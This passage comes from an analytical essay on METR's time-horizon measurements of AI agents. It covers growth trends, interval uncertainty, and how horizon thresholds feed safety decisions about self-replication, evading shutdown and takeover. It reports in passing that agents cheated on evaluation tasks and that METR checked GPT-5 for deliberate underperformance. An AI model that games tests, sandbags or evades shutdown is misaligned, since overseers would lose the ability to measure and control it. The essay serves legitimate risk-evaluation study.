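| Month 8 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Month 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
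| Month 16 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Fitted doubling time | 4 months | 4 months | 5 months |

Halving every horizon subtracts the same amount from each logarithm, so the trend line moves down but keeps its slope. Halving only the latest horizon removes one of the four doublings and flattens the line.

The mistaken penalty on steep slopes and the noise in task lengths both raised the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, which made growth look too fast. Counting failed baselines would also raise horizons, but by a similar amount for every model, so the growth rate would hardly change. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks. If they did, true growth would be faster than the chart indicates.

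An error in the latest model matters less when the record contains more doublings. The table below measures growth from three starting points to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025:

| Starting model | Doublings | Doubling time | Doubling time if Opus 4.5's horizon were half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019, 2 seconds) | 13.2 | 187 days | 202 days |
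| GPT-4 (March 2023, 3.5 minutes) | 6.5 | 151 days | 179 days |
| GPT-4o (May 2024, 5 minutes) | 6.0 | 93 days | 112 days |

These figures use only the first and last models. METR's fitted lines also use the models in between, which reduces the effect of any one bad estimate.

### The long run and the year 2025

Kwa's defence of the trend in his note for METR depends on this long record. He considers the long-run slope one of the most important numbers in the original paper, and thinks horizons spanning several orders of magnitude are enough to estimate it, even if each one is imprecise. For example, he says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. Across that range, a line through only GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 would give doubling times from 163 to 196 days, and a line through all the models would move less.

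He makes the same argument about task lengths, which span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the recorded times were right for the shortest tasks but steadily more inflated for longer ones, reaching twice the true time for the longest, the measured doubling time would be only about 8% too short.

The argument is much weaker for a single year. Kwa relays a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

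A rough calculation supports Cunningham. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which is a doubling every 113 days. If the recorded times are accurate for one-hour tasks but double the true times for five-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 160 minutes and the doubling time would be 193 days, almost exactly the long-run rate. The same error would change the doubling time since 2019 by only about 8%.

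### METR's doubling times

METR published these doubling times for the 50% horizon in January 2026, with 95% intervals where it gave them:

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using TH1 estimates for the three oldest models | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
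| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

According to a second-hand report, the November 2026 update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Comparing this figure with the table would require knowing which models and tasks it covers.

The intervals for growth are much narrower than those for single models' horizons. On TH1, the interval for growth since 2023 runs from 22% below the estimate to 28% above it, while the interval for a typical horizon runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

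Changing the suite still had a large effect. METR describes growth since 2023 as 20% more rapid on TH1.1. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, so the rate of doubling is about 26% higher. The new doubling time of 131 days is barely inside the old interval, even though most of the tasks stayed the same. The two estimates also use slightly different sets of models.

The estimated growth rate since 2019 stayed the same because the GPT-4 models, whose horizons fell most, are near the middle of that period. Lowering points in the middle of a trend changes its curvature more than its slope, and METR found the new trend slightly less straight. The choice of task suite therefore affects whether growth appears to have sped up more than it affects the average rate.

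METR gave no interval for the growth rate since 2024. If six models were spread evenly over 18 months, and each model's estimated time horizon had an independent error of up to a factor of two at the 95% level, a measured doubling time of 89 days would have an interval of about 75 to 110 days. Random errors of that size could not make a true doubling time of 196 days look like 89. But the interval leaves out errors that grow with task length, because they are not independent.

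Other researchers have published intervals for the trend that leave out the uncertainty from METR's sample of tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a line to 32 of the models METR has measured and finds that the 80% horizon doubles every 6.8 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months. That interval reflects how far the models scatter around the line and treats each horizon as exact. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) resamples the models 10,000 times to project when horizons will reach a working week or year, and acknowledges that its ranges omit the task uncertainty.

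That analysis also leaves out every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, because METR does so in its own fits. Excluding estimates by their size can bias the slope, even though it makes sense to exclude unreliable ones. If two models with true horizons of 15 hours are released at the same time, and their estimates are 11 and 20 hours, only the low estimate enters the fit. An alternative, borrowed from survival analysis, is to keep the second model in the fit as "at least 16 hours".

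*Think Fast* (2026), which estimates horizons for work without written reasoning, also reports noisy horizons but an exponential trend that holds when any one model or benchmark is left out. Its doubling times range from 246 to 387 days across task categories, though some categories contain few benchmarks. When the analysis includes longer tasks, the doubling time is 319 days, with an interval of 155 to 612. A central estimate can therefore stay fairly stable while its interval still allows growth about twice or half as fast.

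### Whether growth has sped up

On TH1, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 included the long-run figure of 196 days, so the data did not establish a speed-up. The TH1.1 interval excludes that figure, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is further evidence of a speed-up. If horizons had doubled every 196 days from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about two and a half hours in February 2026, half the lower end of its interval. Even starting from 6.9 minutes, the top of GPT-4's interval, its horizon would have been slightly below that lower end.

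*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January results, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of computing spending. The reasoning is plausible because developers can multiply a small budget much faster than a large one.

Starting the trend line in 2024 exaggerates the change because the line begins at a low point. GPT-4o's horizon of 5 minutes was hardly longer than that of GPT-4, which had come out 14 months earlier. Starting with GPT-4 instead raises the doubling time in the two-model calculation from 93 days to 151.

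*I underestimated AI capabilities again* shows that the dispute changed a one-year forecast only a little. In January 2026 its author, Ajeya Cotra, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. When METR then estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she decided that her forecasts for software engineering had been too conservative, though she did not take the number literally. Lee was more cautious and thought the apparent acceleration in those months might be a statistical artifact.

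A real speed-up in horizons doesn't necessarily mean that ability improved faster. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, on which one extra unit always represents the same improvement. He thinks no measure of AI capability has such a scale. For example, in Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability can lengthen a horizon a lot. Almost half of the doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 happened while horizons were between 3.5 and 30 minutes. But the flat stretch can't explain the doubling every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, since both models' horizons were above it. Cunningham's concern about long tasks does apply to that period.

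Evidence from other measures mostly favours a speed-up, at least for work that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It finds none on WeirdML V2, but a change in the rate would be hard to detect there because only about a year of results predates reasoning models.

METR also examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae reports that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3, which allows for more than statistical error. It warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according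 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Naam disagrees that progress on benchmarks carries over to real work. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look less discouraging. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

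A logistic curve through each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes to 16. The growth rates differ because the slope fell from 1 to 0.66. If the slope had been 0.8 in both months, both horizons would have doubled about every three and a third months. Two success rates per month are too few to tell whether the changing or the constant slope is closer to the truth, particularly for an 80% horizon far below two hours. Naam may be right about short tasks, but the 50% horizon can grow fast even when the 80% horizon grows slowly.

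### Curves that agree about the past

A doubling time describes the future only if growth stays exponential. Moss tested this assumption by fitting METR's TH1.1 results, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with four curves for how ability changes over time:

- a straight line, which gives exponential growth in horizons with a constant doubling time
- a quadratic, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter
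- a power law, which can bend either way but came out as accelerating
- a saturating curve, in which progress levels off

Moss used the same item-response model of the tasks each time, so only the shape of progress differed. The four versions had nearly identical average squared errors in predicting the test results, at about 0.067, and their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, too little for him to choose between them. A METR researcher suggested that results from models going back to 2019 would count against some of the curves. When Moss added the older models, the scores differed by at most about three points, although all the smooth curves fit poorly around a visible kink in the trend.

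Past measurements help little in choosing between growth curves, as an invented example shows. Suppose a trend that is straight on a logarithmic scale doubles horizons every four months and reaches 6 hours today. A slightly accelerating curve can stay within 23% of that line throughout the past three years, a difference far too small to detect with uncertainty intervals of a factor of two. Four years from now, the straight line gives a horizon of about 12 working years. The accelerating curve gives one about 60 times as long, and a curve that decelerates equally slightly gives about ten working weeks.

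Moss's forecasts also depend on the choice of curve. He calculated when the 80% horizon would reach 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding. With equal weight on the quadratic and the power law, the average date was about April 2031. The straight line put it roughly 1.7 years later, while the saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of even one month. Switching between his two definitions of the 80% horizon, which differ by about a factor of ten, moved the 2031 date by only about 0.9 years. Kwa describes the same sensitivity to the curve's shape in the AI Futures forecasting model, where the assumption about how quickly doublings get easier can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

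The choice of curve can also come from a theory of what drives progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that horizons and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They combine this with a model in which spending on compute also leads to better algorithms, and derive that horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. Their model excludes the possibility that AI research speeds itself up without more compute, so someone who expects that would reject the delay. Statistical uncertainty in the long-run rate has a much smaller effect on the date. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a one-month 50% horizon arrives about ten months later with a doubling time of 223 days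 than with one of 162 days, the two ends of METR's interval.

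## Decisions that depend on a horizon threshold

If a horizon estimate is twice as long as it should be and horizons double every four months, a forecast based on it will be four months early. That error is tolerable in a forecast, but it matters more when a developer or regulator has promised to act once models pass a certain threshold, because it can lead them to misjudge whether a model has passed it. METR has used horizons for several judgements of this kind.

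### The 20-hour argument

In its reports on OpenAI's models, METR considers two main dangers. AI could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or it could "replicate" on its own, which means acquiring resources, keeping them and evading shutdown. METR thinks an AI takeover is unlikely if models can do neither.

METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and concluded that slightly better successors were also unlikely to pose these dangers. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used other evidence besides test scores. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

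METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max uses specific horizon levels. The model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR wanted an upper bound on what OpenAI might have within six months, and calculated it in three steps:

1. Resample the results to get many plausible pairs of values, each with a current horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models.
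2. Extend each pair into the future, starting 60 days before the measurement, since OpenAI could have been using an equally capable model internally before the release.
3. For each future date, take the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, five times the measured horizon. On a log scale, very roughly half of that factor comes from uncertainty about the current horizon and half from growth. METR thought most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose either danger.

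An agent with a 20-hour horizon would fail at least half the time on longer projects, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about five hours. Agents also did much worse in messy settings than on METR's tasks, and some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Checking and correcting an AI's code probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it by hand, at least in some areas, so no agent can make that work ten times faster unless people mostly stop checking.

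The 20 hours is therefore a level METR considered safe, not the point at which it expected danger to begin. The conclusion also depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify, for example that OpenAI had told METR about any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR also warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend.

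METR checked whether different scoring would change its conclusion. Counting cheating as success and removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR called this "far from concerning", which is reasonable for the model itself. But if the projection rose in the same proportion, the worst case for April would be about 26 hours, above the level METR had cleared. The margin was therefore thinner than the separate checks suggest, although METR had good reasons to reject this scoring. It considered the cheating unambiguous and had looked for faults only in tasks the model failed.

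### After the 20-hour bound

The projection covered only OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's soon exceeded it. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours in February 2026, corrected that to about 12 hours in March, and put Claude Mythos Preview's at "at least 16 hours" in May. These figures come from a newer task suite, and the interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so they don't prove the projection wrong. But a bound on one company's models doesn't apply to the rest of the industry. METR had already planned to address this problem by assessing whole companies and combining the results into assessments of the industry (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025).

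The 20-hour argument would no longer have worked for the newer models. The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, which is above 20 hours even without adding six months of growth. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper limit was 40 hours under METR's usual scoring rule. METR still concluded, based on evidence other than the horizon, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

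Horizons also played a minor role in METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says that its horizon estimates, which it had not collected for the review, informed its impressions of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished evidence, including results from internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research.

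By November 2026, second-hand reports of METR's new results put the leading models' time horizon at about a working week, twice the level METR had cleared a year earlier. This removes one reason for reassurance, but it doesn't show that the models are dangerous.

### Three rules for acting on an interval

Suppose a developer has promised stricter safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon above eight hours. It could act when the upper limit of the interval passes eight hours, when the estimate does, or when the lower limit does. Applied to four of METR's results, the rules would have worked as follows:

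| Model | Date METR published the result | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Rules that call for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | Upper limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | About 14.5 hours (6 to 98 hours) | Upper limit, estimate |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55 hours) | All three |

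Among these models, the choice of rule moves the date of action by 20 weeks. More generally, the delay between the upper-limit rule and the lower-limit rule is

doubling time × log₂(upper limit / lower limit)

If the time horizon doubles every four months and the interval extends a factor of two each way, the delay is eight months. If the interval is as wide as the corrected one for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, the delay is almost 15 months.

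A developer that acts on the upper limit may hold back a harmless model or pay for unnecessary safeguards, while one that acts on the lower limit may miss a danger. The point estimate is about equally likely to be too high or too low, so a developer should use it only if the two mistakes are about equally bad.

If one could treat the interval as a statement of probability, the best rule would be to act when the chance of being above the threshold exceeds

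cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

The upper-limit rule triggers action at a 2.5% chance that the horizon exceeds the threshold, which makes sense if a missed danger is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. The lower-limit rule requires a 97.5% chance, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed danger. That weighting is hard to justify for a catastrophic risk, though it could be reasonable for a rule that imposes heavy fines.

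The rules also give developers different incentives. Under the lower-limit rule, a test with few long tasks helps a developer avoid the safeguards, because the resulting wide interval keeps the lower limit down. Under the upper-limit rule, the developer benefits from better measurement, because a narrower interval can exempt a model whose true horizon is below the threshold.

METR's 20-hour argument is a version of the upper-limit rule with growth added. OpenAI was similarly cautious about biological and chemical risks, where the evidence isn't a time-horizon estimate. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

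### The chance that Opus 4.5 was above eight hours

For Opus 4.5, the estimate is below eight hours and the upper limit is above it, so a developer might want a probability. A simple way to get one is to assume that the logarithm of the horizon has a normal distribution centred on the estimate. The intervals are lopsided, and the question is about values above the estimate, so we use the upper side to set the spread:

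standard error = log(upper limit / estimate) / 1.96

METR's two sets of figures then give:

| Suite | Estimate (minutes) | Upper limit (minutes) | Standard error of log h | Chance of more than 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 289 | 1,268 | 0.75 | 25% |
| TH1.1 | 320 | 729 | 0.42 | 17% |

The TH1.1 estimate is closer to the threshold, but its chance of exceeding the threshold is lower, at 17% rather than 25%, because the interval is narrower. At 25%, acting is worthwhile if a missed danger is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and at 17% it has to be about five times as bad.

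These percentages are rough. Using the lower side of each interval instead would give 15% and 10%. Moreover, a bootstrap interval measures how much the estimate would vary with other tasks, not how probable each true horizon is. To get a probability for one model, we also need to specify what we believed about it before testing.

For example, suppose the trend led us to expect a horizon of four hours, with a 95% range of two to eight hours. Combining this with the TH1.1 result by Bayes' rule gives a best guess of four and a half hours, and the chance of more than eight hours falls from 17% to about 2%. These figures are correct if the initial expectation is correct. But basing that expectation on the trend makes a sudden jump look unlikely, and METR said it could not rule out sudden jumps.

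Errors that the bootstrap leaves out can matter even more. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human times of a factor of 2.3, which could change the 17% to 85% or to less than 1%. This is less of a problem if the threshold is defined by METR's own task times, because the same error would affect both the threshold and the model's estimated horizon. It is a serious problem if the threshold comes from an argument about real work, such as what an AI system could do if it could complete tasks that take a person a working day.

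### Ruling out a threshold

To show that an agent's horizon is below eight hours, an evaluator needs tasks of about that length or longer that the agent fails. Suppose the evaluator uses only eight-hour tasks and wants to rule out a 50% success rate at the 2.5% level. The table shows roughly how many independent tasks would give an even chance of doing so:

| Agent's true 50% horizon | Tasks needed, β = 1 | Tasks needed, β = 0.6 |
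|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 13 |
| 2 hours | 11 | 25 |
| 4 hours | 35 | 91 |

Showing that an agent is below the threshold takes few eight-hour tasks if its horizon is far below it, but might take more than METR has ever had if its horizon is half the threshold. Fitting a curve reduces the number of long tasks needed because it also uses results from shorter tasks, but this works only if the curve has the right shape.

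METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included two software projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each. Failures on tasks longer than the threshold are relevant evidence that an agent's horizon falls below it, but an agent with a 50% chance of completing each project would still fail both a quarter of the time, if the outcomes were independent. The repeated attempts add little evidence because agents tend to pass or fail a given task consistently.

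METR also checked whether its suite was hard enough to measure a longer horizon. It combined the best result that any agent had achieved on each task into an imaginary agent. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. METR considers these figures biased upwards because they include every agent's lucky runs. They suggest that the suite was hard enough to measure a model with a horizon under three hours, but not that it was hard enough to identify a 20-hour agent. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 should help with higher thresholds if the leading models fail enough of them.

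A few disputed results can also determine whether a model is below a threshold. METR's software flagged 27 of the 385 longer runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the upper limit from 10 hours to 6. Under the upper-limit rule with an eight-hour threshold, whether the developer had to act would have depended on how those 14 runs were scored.

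### How growth uses up the margin

An evaluation describes one model at one time, but a decision usually has to hold until the next evaluation. If horizons double every four months, the leading horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) in *m* months, which is about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six.

A margin for growth has to cover more than the time between tests. According to METR, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and significant time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it. METR also skips some models, and a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it to the public.

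Suppose the threshold is 40 hours, the upper limit is twice the estimate, and evaluations take place every three months. Suppose also that the developer has each model for 60 days before testing, as in METR's projection. The highest estimate that leaves enough room is then

40 / (2 × 1.68 × 1.41) ≈ 8.5 hours

An evaluator who waited for an estimate near 40 hours would be acting about nine months late by this standard.

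Testing more often can reduce the margin. Halving the gap between evaluations to six weeks lowers the growth factor from 1.68 to 1.30. Getting the same benefit from a narrower interval would require about 2.6 times as many independent tasks near the horizon. When new tasks take people weeks, testing more often is probably cheaper, at least while models still fail some of the existing tasks.

### What horizons don't say about research speed

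The first danger METR describes is about how much AI speeds up research, and a time horizon doesn't convert directly into a speed-up. Kwa pointed out in his note for METR that the conversion requires knowing how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and doing the rest of the work themselves. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation, since the remaining failures may take more work to fix.

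Suppose an agent completes 80% of a researcher's tasks, and the researcher checks every result and redoes the failures. If checking takes 15% of the time the work would take, the researcher needs 35% of the original time and gets through the tasks 2.9 times as fast. If checking takes 40%, the researcher is only 1.7 times as fast. The agent's success rate is the same in both cases, so its time horizon could be the same too.

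Naam concludes from the gap between benchmarks and company data that it is time to rely on data from real work. OpenAI publishes some, including its agents' success rates and what its researchers said they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that a team with agents gets as much done as a team 1.7 times its size without them. The answers suggest how much researchers value the tools, but the choice was hypothetical, and OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

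### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a more ambitious attempt to measure the speed-up itself. Anthropic's own threshold is the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

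Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached that line, and invited METR to examine the claim. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal test scores and information about training, and interviewing staff. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before (range 1.3 to 3 times). More computing power didn't explain the change. METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted.

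This threshold is much closer to the actual concern than a number of hours, but the three rules still disagree because the upper end of the range is above two, the lower end is below two, and the best guess is right at the threshold. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold.

The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts all progress or only the part due to AI. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress has gone from one year per year to two, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra year, and the acceleration due to AI alone would be a factor of about 1.8. On that best guess, total progress would reach the threshold, but the part due to AI would fall just short.

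Direct measurement also requires outsiders to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. It is slow, too. The trend in Anthropic's test scores steepened around October 2025, and METR's study came out in November 2026. Some delay is unavoidable, because it takes several models to tell a faster trend from one unusually good result.

Internal access reveals models that public measurements miss. Zvi reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR's public horizon chart can't show this kind of change, because METR publishes horizons only for public models.

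### When horizon thresholds are still useful

The best argument for keeping horizon thresholds is that outsiders can check them. METR's list of evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without the companies' involvement. A study like the one at Anthropic requires access, which a company can refuse. Horizons also let evaluators compare every developer's models in the same unit, and evaluators can measure a model's horizon before the model has had time to affect anyone's research.

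Their errors are also often on the safe side. METR treated its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world ability. Its study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found little or no productivity gain from AI, even though models had hour-long horizons at the time. A low horizon is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent can't automate research. The exception is work with thorough automatic tests, where agents have completed some projects far longer than their horizons suggest.

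A high horizon is much weaker evidence of danger. The agent may be good only at tasks that programs can score, or it may fail too few tasks in the suite for us to measure its horizon. METR now recommends that assessments focus instead on whether training may be hiding signs of misalignment, whether a developer's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating the growth of capabilities. This change is sensible for the leading models, because their horizons are the hardest to measure.

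Developers further behind can still use a horizon to trigger that kind of investigation, but the trigger has to allow for the time the investigation takes. If it takes 11 weeks, horizons will grow by another 55% in the meantime, so the 8.5-hour limit in the earlier example falls to about 5.5 hours. A trigger this low would produce many false alarms, but each would lead to an investigation rather than a cancelled release.
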